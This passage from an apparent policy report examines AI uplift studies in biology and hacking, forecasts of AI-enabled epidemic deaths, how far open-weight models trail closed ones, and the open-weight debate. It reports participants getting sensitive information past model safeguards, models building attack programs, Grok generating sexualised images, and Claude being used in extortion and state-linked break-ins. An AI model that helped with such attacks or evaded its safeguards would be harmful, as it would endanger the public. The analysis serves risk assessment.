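The trial's designers expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the main tasks, and with about 75 people in each group, a gap that large would have been easy to detect. But so few people finished them that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Even if AI had doubled the odds, the trial would probably have found no significant difference.

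Rare successes are harder still to detect. Suppose AI enables 1 person in 100 to do something that nobody could do without it. In a group of 77 people using AI, there is a 46% chance that no one succeeds, in which case the researchers would see no uplift.

The set-up could also overstate or understate how much AI would help a real attacker. A real attacker would have to buy materials, equip a laboratory and join the tasks into one project, which participants didn't have to do. But participants worked only during study hours, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. A patient attacker might learn to use the same models better.

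METR (2026), which tests AI models, notes that other developers may also take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Four leading models came out while the trial was running. Four people had spent more than a year preparing the trial, and it cost $1.9 million. METR suggests running trials like this about twice a year, so that companies can tighten their safeguards if one finds a large effect. It acknowledges that this doesn't work for releases that can't be reversed, such as open weights.

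### Why written tests give a different answer

AI helped novices far more on written and computer-based problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with AI and with only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one task each, under one of the two conditions. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

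Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. That comparison favors the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question while the novices had ample time. The models alone often did better than novices using them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

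*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written and laboratory studies. The two studies used many of the same models, so better AI can't explain the gap between their results, but the scoring might explain some of it. A wrong answer on a written test loses only the marks for that question, while one bad step may make a whole laboratory procedure fail.

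Suppose a procedure has 20 essential steps, and nobody catches a mistake until the end. If AI raises a novice's accuracy on each step from 40% to 80%, their score on a written test of the steps doubles, but their chance of getting all 20 right is still only about 1%. If a later model raises accuracy from 80% to 95%, the test score rises by less than a fifth, but the chance of complete success rises to 36%. Written tests may therefore exaggerate the practical effect of early models and understate that of later ones.

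Some of the mistakes in the laboratory trial came from the AI. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the advice was often wrong. An expert might have noticed, but a novice would order the wrong materials and lose days. The researchers also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, which is a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to current models.

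So a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle. It still seems to have mattered, since both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single AI model. But more than half the internet group managed to grow cells, which is supposed to depend on tacit knowledge. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity specialists risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

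### Companies' own trials

AI companies also run small trials before releasing a model and report them in system cards, which describe the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write complete instructions for producing a difficult virus. Graders checked the instructions for 18 critical errors, each of which would make the procedure fail.

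The 12 people using Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, and the 10 using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, made 6.6. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than a group of six who had only the internet. No participant's instructions would have worked, and even the best contained two critical errors. An earlier group using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the group using the newer Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped, but the difference may also be due to chance because the groups were so small.

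Some trials have tiny comparison groups, or none. In June 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 by having seven chemists with PhDs plan with the model and three plan with only the internet. It reported significant uplift, mostly moderate, but one unusually good or bad chemist among the three could have changed the result. In a biology trial, five teams of three used the model, and none produced a plan without critical gaps. No teams worked without the model, so there is no way to tell from the trial how much it helped.

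A harmless exercise gave a stronger sign that AI can replace scarce expertise, at least in planning. Pairs of one biologist and one AI specialist planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Using Mythos 5, two of the three pairs without a plant specialist beat all three pairs that had one. The pairs had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the pairs with a plant specialist did slightly better, though graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. As a precaution, the company treats both models as able to help people with basic technical training make dangerous weapons.

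For Mythos Preview, Anthropic defined uplift relative to the tools of 2023, when models were much weaker. This baseline is sensible for tracking AI's progress, but it doesn't measure the marginal risk of a new release.

Novices and biologists with PhDs are not the only likely attackers. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, lone attackers gain mainly information and help with problems, while organized groups can combine that help with their own skills and equipment. States gain less relative to what they can already do, but a small improvement may matter more in their hands. METR notes that trials with teams of experts will be much harder to run than trials with novices.

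### Hackers and AI agents

In cybersecurity, a practice task can be almost the same as a real attack, because breaking into a test computer takes much the same skills as breaking into somebody else's. Two studies from February 2026 used "capture the flag" contests, in which competitors solve hacking puzzles. Neither study gives a figure for uplift that could go into the welfare sum.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed people who used AI during a live 24-hour contest with 17 new challenges. The researchers also ran AI agents on the same challenges without human help. The study compares people using AI with AI alone, but measuring uplift requires comparing them with similar people who don't have AI. Schachner (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who attempted a national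 contest's challenges using a set of AI agents. The student could try many approaches quickly, but one person's results can't show how a typical novice would do.

Human trials may also become less relevant in this field. If an agent can carry out an attack from start to finish, its user's skill hardly matters, and the agent's own success rate is a better estimate of p.

### What forecasters expect

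Trials don't show how many people would attempt an attack or how many would die, so researchers usually ask experts to estimate those numbers. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The median specialist put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% a year if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

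Most participants expected AI to pass that test only after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that o3 had passed it by April 2025.

The survey also asked about safeguards. The specialists' median estimate of the risk was 1.25% a year if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus. It fell to 0.4% if the most advanced models also had to be proprietary and protected against users who try to trick them, and if suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% estimate assumes all these measures together, so it doesn't show how much keeping models proprietary would reduce the risk. Screening controls access to synthetic DNA, a rival good that complements the knowledge, and would still hinder an attacker who had an open-weight model.

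A second survey by the same institute gives some reason to doubt the 1.5%. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 77 forecasters after o3 had passed the virology test. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, although the earlier panel had said its estimate would be 1.5% if an AI passed the test. The comparison is inexact, because the panels differed and the second survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. Still, people may be poor at predicting how an event will change their beliefs. The estimates also varied widely, with the middle half running from 0.005% to 1%.

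These forecasters predicted the laboratory trial's results before seeing them. Their median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish, but the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. Forecasters in one survey underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test, while those in the other overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory.

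After learning the results, 65 of them answered again, and their median estimate of the risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty kept their estimate, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. Parry and colleagues also asked them to suppose that a later trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, and their median estimate in that case was 0.7%. A fivefold uplift would thus only about double the initial estimate of 0.3%, presumably because making a virus is only one of the things an attacker has to do.

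### From uplift to deaths

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to convert a trial result into an estimate of deaths. The paper's model covers lone attackers and very small groups. It multiplies estimates of the number of people who could make a virus, the share of them who would try, the share of those who would get past the authorities, the chance that an attack would start an epidemic, and the number of people who would die.

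Righetti considers a scenario in which AI lets another 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus of moderate complexity and also helps attackers plan. Without new safeguards, the estimated yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% ranges for the two probabilities overlap, at 0.02% to 1.4% and 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. Righetti also took part in the laboratory trial and the 2025 survey, so the three sources are not fully independent.

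The LessWrong post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* applies similar reasoning to open weights. Its author estimates that an open-weight model able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if no such model were open and hosted models had good safeguards. Most of these deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which the author says killed about 30 million people. The author puts the added chance at "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. Exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths, so reaching 100,000 requires a chance nearer 0.33%, or some allowance for deadlier pandemics.

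Righetti's estimate of 12,000 additional deaths a year is about an eighth of that. Righetti expects a bigger rise in the chance of an epidemic, but expects an epidemic to kill 2.5 million people rather than 30 million.

If a life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. The author doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are worth that much, but still thinks release would probably do more good than harm, because it would help outside researchers study how to keep AI under control and make the public more aware of the danger. The author puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or 1.6 billion people. A year of open weights would then prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered expected deaths by more than 1 part in 16,000.

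Nobody can measure an effect that small, and it might be in the opposite direction. The author concedes that open weights could also help outsiders build more powerful AI, and expects release to become harmful on balance once models can speed up progress in AI research by about half, or copy themselves and keep running without human help. Releasing models that greatly speed up weapons research would probably also be harmful on balance.

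One commenter objected that the benefit would be smaller because safety researchers had mostly worked with small open models and hardly used the largest ones. Others thought 0.1% was too low, or worried that a state such as North Korea could adapt a model it was unable to build. The estimate applies only to the first such model, since a second would add much less risk.

### How many people would try

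Another commenter pointed out that terrorists ignore many cheap ways of doing great damage, which suggests that very few people want to kill as many as possible. The author replied that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify the estimate. They disagree about the number of attackers, which trials of uplift can't settle.

Suppose that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a dangerous virus by one percentage point. In the laboratory trial, that would have added less than one success to the AI group, so nobody would have noticed it. But Righetti's model includes about 20 million of these graduates, and one percentage point of them is 200,000 people. The model assumes that 0.03 in every million capable graduates would try in a given year, that a fifth of attacks would start an epidemic, and that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people.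 Leaving out attackers whom the police stop, the extra expected deaths per year are

200,000 × 0.03/1,000,000 × 0.2 × 2,500,000 = 3,000

The result is proportional to the share who try, which is the least certain number in it.

| Capable people who try each year | Extra attempts | Extra expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 per million | one every 1,700 years | 300 |
| 0.03 per million | one every 170 years | 3,000 |
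| 0.3 per million | one every 17 years | 30,000 |

The historical record can do little to narrow this down. If 200,000 people had been capable for 50 years, the chance of seeing no attempts would be 97% at the lowest rate, 74% at the middle rate and 5% at the highest. Fifty years without an attempt would be evidence against the highest rate but would barely help distinguish the other two.

The rate may also change, because people newly enabled by AI might be more or less inclined to attack than those who can make a virus today, most of whom have spent years training as scientists. The LessWrong post adds that one widely reported attack could inspire imitators, as mass shootings have. Righetti's model already assumes that the rate among capable graduates would double, to 0.06 per million, if AI could help them both make a virus and plan an attack.

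## The record of released and withheld AI models

Estimates of how many deaths an open-weight model might cause are based on the assumption that somebody will release a sufficiently capable one. By December 2026, several open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. Past releases show how soon capable open-weight models become available and provide some evidence of how people use them.

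### How long closed models stay ahead

A developer can control who has a capability only until somebody publishes an open-weight model that has it too. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long that takes. For each major open-weight model, Raschka calculated the time between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high and the day the open model's weights were released. The scores came from the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to compare models over time.

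The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights later that month, 95 days after a closed model had reached the same score. It published the weights of an upgraded version, K3.1 Pro, on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. DeepSeek-R1, which alarmed American legislators in early 2025, trailed closed models by 130 days, and Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026, trailed them by 175 days.

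On 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, but it was now 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The research group Epoch AI averages over these changes in the lag. For each day from January to late May 2026, it looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model, allowing for statistical error. It also did a stricter calculation that required the open model to score higher.

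Both methods may understate the gap. Closed laboratories don't release all their best models, and open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret, perhaps because developers tune them to the public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public tests and eight private ones.

Two groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking specifically. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses short hacking puzzles and simulated attacks on whole networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates the lag from a combined hacking score.

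| Estimate | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, K3.1 Pro on the day of its release | General | 2 |
| Epoch AI, average for January to May 2026 | General | 4, or 6 by the stricter method |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General | 4–6 on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking for most of 2025, so that lag seems to have shortened. It is still longer than K3.1 Pro's two-month lag in general ability.

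Kimi K3 fell well short of the leading models in UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In tests on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, K3 never gained full control of its target, whereas the leading closed models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no defenders and had been deliberately built with a way in.

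The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An attacker may get more help from a weaker model that complies than from a stronger one that refuses, so the lag for attackers may be shorter than the tests suggest.

Hosting a model doesn't entirely stop rivals from copying it. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) recounts the White House science adviser's accusation that Moonshot built K3 by distillation, training it on the answers of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If such copying works well, λ, the rate at which outsiders find substitutes, depends partly on how carefully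 the closed laboratories check their customers.

### The head start from Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public to give defenders time. It had found that the model could build sophisticated attack programs without human help, and it expected other models to do the same before long. Only selected organizations got access, through Project Glasswing. Mozilla made 271 repairs to Firefox as a result. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), defenders in the project found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, a count that includes vulnerabilities whether or not repairs were installed.

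People disagree about how long the head start lasted. *Model Panic*, from the American think tank R Street, argues that the capability spread within weeks. Two security companies, Aisle and Vidoc, got comparable results on the same programs by running several older open-weight models in parallel. The Japanese company Sakana AI also reported that Fugu, a system that coordinates models in a similar way, matched Mythos.

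These results are weaker evidence than they seem. Aisle and Vidoc searched programs in which Anthropic had already announced flaws, which is easier than searching without knowing where to look. Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. K3 failed to take control of any of its 41 targets, which suggests that in July open-weight models were still well behind at the later stages.

R Street also puts GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June, within one percentage point of the leading American models. That figure, whatever test it comes from, is a poor guide to hacking ability, since CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

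Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, came much closer. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working attack programs in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues, who wrote Anthropic's analysis of the model, concluded in late September that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of GLM-5.3, but the attack results support the comparison.

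The head start thus lasted about five months, close to the 168-day window that Landolt and colleagues had calculated.

People can also use open-weight models to turn software repairs into attacks. Firefox's developers publish changes to its code before users receive the updated browser, so anyone can study a repair while most copies of Firefox still have the flaw. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn such repairs into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. A defender who finds a flaw first must therefore also deliver the repair quickly, and developers may need to shorten the time between publishing a repair and shipping it.

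### Documented misuse

Faked sexual images of real people (sexual deepfakes) are the best-measured harm from open-weight models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 versions of open image models on public websites that users had adapted to depict a particular person. People had downloaded these versions almost 15 million times since late 2022. About 96% depicted women, and many were intended for making sexual images without the person's consent.

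The study counted tools and downloads. One person may download a model and never use it, while another makes thousands of pictures, so these counts don't measure how many images exist or how many people they have hurt. They are still good evidence of demand, and they fit the judgement of Kapoor and colleagues that open models add considerably to this particular risk.

A hosted model has done the same kind of harm very quickly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days around New Year 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X could restrict the feature centrally, which nobody could do for the 35,000 downloadable models once people had copies. But the company did so only after the images had caused a scandal, although it could have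 acted earlier.

Hackers have used hosted models too. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude in a data theft and extortion campaign against at least 17 organizations. In November it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 targets and had broken into a few. Anthropic banned the accounts involved. The break-in at Hugging Face, which came mainly from an unreleased OpenAI model, shows that a withheld model can still do damage.

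Few comparable reports exist about the most capable open-weight language models. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out in early October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, though its weights had been out for more than a month. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

The lack of reported attacks using downloaded models only slightly weakens the case that releasing them is dangerous, because such misuse is hard to detect. Anthropic could describe the attacks made with Claude because the attackers' requests passed through its computers. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 privately sends nothing to Zhipu, its developer. The victim may find malicious code months later, or never, and the code doesn't show which model wrote it.

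If investigators had a 10% chance of tracing any given attack to GLM-5.3 within the first month, there would be a 59% chance of no reports even after five serious attacks. The published cases therefore make open language models look safer, relative to hosted ones, than they are. Deepfake models are easier to count only because people share them on websites that display download counts.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) likewise warn against mistaking the absence of catastrophes for evidence of safety. A month without incidents is evidence against a wave of attacks as visible as the Kia thefts, but it is hardly any evidence against the risk of a rare disaster.

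### Training models without the dangerous material

Users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. A developer who wants to publish weights more safely may therefore try to keep the model from learning dangerous skills.

Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data and from the practice tasks used later in training, but kept general programming material. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reports the results of Moonshot's test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

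| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have gained about 57 percentage points over K3. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth, leaving K3.1 Pro more than twice as successful as K3.

The likely reason is that hacking and ordinary programming use many of the same skills. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. A model that good at programming can probably infer much of what the missing material would have taught it. Because the skills overlap, removing more material might also make the model worse at its ordinary work.

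AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as not wanting to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a more limited aim than making a harmless model. Moonshot seems to have met this aim among open models, since the released K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek's model and the uncut version would have scored above it. By the standard of marginal risk, the cuts made a difference because they left K3.1 Pro weaker than a model attackers could already download. But this depended on DeepSeek having released its model. If every developer stays just behind the last release, a single less careful one can raise the limit for all of them.

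The cuts probably hurt defenders somewhat as well. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organizations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Those organizations need the same skill at finding flaws that the test measures.

Filtering has had better results in biology. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models from scratch with and without documents related to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about these threats but did as well on unrelated topics. The researchers also found it far harder to teach the missing material to the filtered models than to models with earlier kinds of protection. Specialist facts about disease agents are probably easier to separate from a model's other abilities than hacking is from programming.

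The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, so filtering does not stop a model from explaining facts that a user finds elsewhere. The models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters. K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 400 times as many, and a model of that size might infer more of what its developers left out.

OpenAI's attempt at filtering for gpt-oss-120b was ineffective. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting.

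### The argument over restricting open models

In 2025 American companies seemed to be settling on a compromise of publishing models somewhat behind the best and keeping the best closed. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) describes how OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because its closed models were stronger, while Meta delayed its largest open model and cited new safety concerns.

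Chinese companies left a narrower gap. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index at launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

An essay in AI Frontiers objects to the compromise because it would leave everyone dependent on a few companies. It recommends that governments allow powerful open models by default, and restrict them only when there is confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Users can inspect an open model, adapt it and keep their data private. By August 2025, developers had shared 140,000 adapted versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen.

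The worry about dependence gained support in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department's export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide for 18 days. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own machines could keep using it. R Street argues that such interruptions drive customers to Chinese models, though it doesn't estimate how many switched.

The demand for confident evidence has held up less well. The essay said that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Within eight months Anthropic had a model that could build sophisticated attacks on its own, and about five months after that a comparable model was free to download. The essay concedes that a developer may be unable to withdraw an open model if dangers emerge after release. A government that waited for confident evidence of harm from GLM-5.3 could restrict only later models.

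R Street argues that restricting one model doesn't control a capability, and only determines who can use it easily and who must look elsewhere. GLM-5.3 showed that this is roughly right about governments and specialist companies. The argument is less convincing about opportunistic attackers, because having to look elsewhere is often enough to stop them. Aisle, Vidoc and Sakana had the skill to make several models work together, but most opportunistic attackers don't. The delay also gave defenders time to repair flaws before GLM-5.3 arrived, and anyone who has installed the repairs is protected from attacks that use those flaws.

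Stout, writing for the website Truth on the Market, would police the companies that provide access to models, rather than the weights themselves. These companies see payments, new accounts and patterns of use, so they can often stop abuse at the lowest cost. The attacks that Anthropic detected support this view. The argument may also apply to some users of open-weight models, since a model the size of K3 needs so many chips that most people will rent access from a company able to monitor them. But an attacker with enough hardware can run the model without any such company, and sophisticated attackers are the most likely to have that hardware.

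Stout also regards open models as part of the defence, because expensive subscriptions can't protect billions of devices. The best-known example is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to analyse the break-in at its own company. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly, which is another instance of the weakest-link problem.

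Özcan and colleagues see the irreversibility of release as a reason to wait. They would open models in stages, taking each step only when there is credible evidence that developers and governments can manage the risks. The record supports their worry, since Zhipu can't take back GLM-5.3.

The record also shows a problem with the evidence Özcan and colleagues ask for. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A strict rule requiring proof of safety could therefore keep every capable model closed indefinitely. Özcan and colleagues ask only for credible evidence, but someone must still decide how much is enough. They would put the burden of proof on those who want to release a model, while AI Frontiers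 would put it on those who want to restrict one. Where the tests are inconclusive, as they are for biology, the choice of who bears that burden determines whether a model is released.

Waiting also works only as long as other developers wait. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that one company can publish a model that another considers too dangerous. Something close to this happened when Zhipu released GLM-5.3 without the access limits Anthropic had placed on Mythos Preview. One company's restraint can allow months for repairing software, but a longer delay would require an agreement or rules that bind the other developers.

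Neither of the two leading AI powers has such rules yet. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models reportedly doesn't cover open ones. In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws, according to AsiaOne. R Street thinks Beijing may also limit foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, the lag between open and closed models could grow quickly, because the best American open-weight model in early December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost twice K3.1 Pro's lag.
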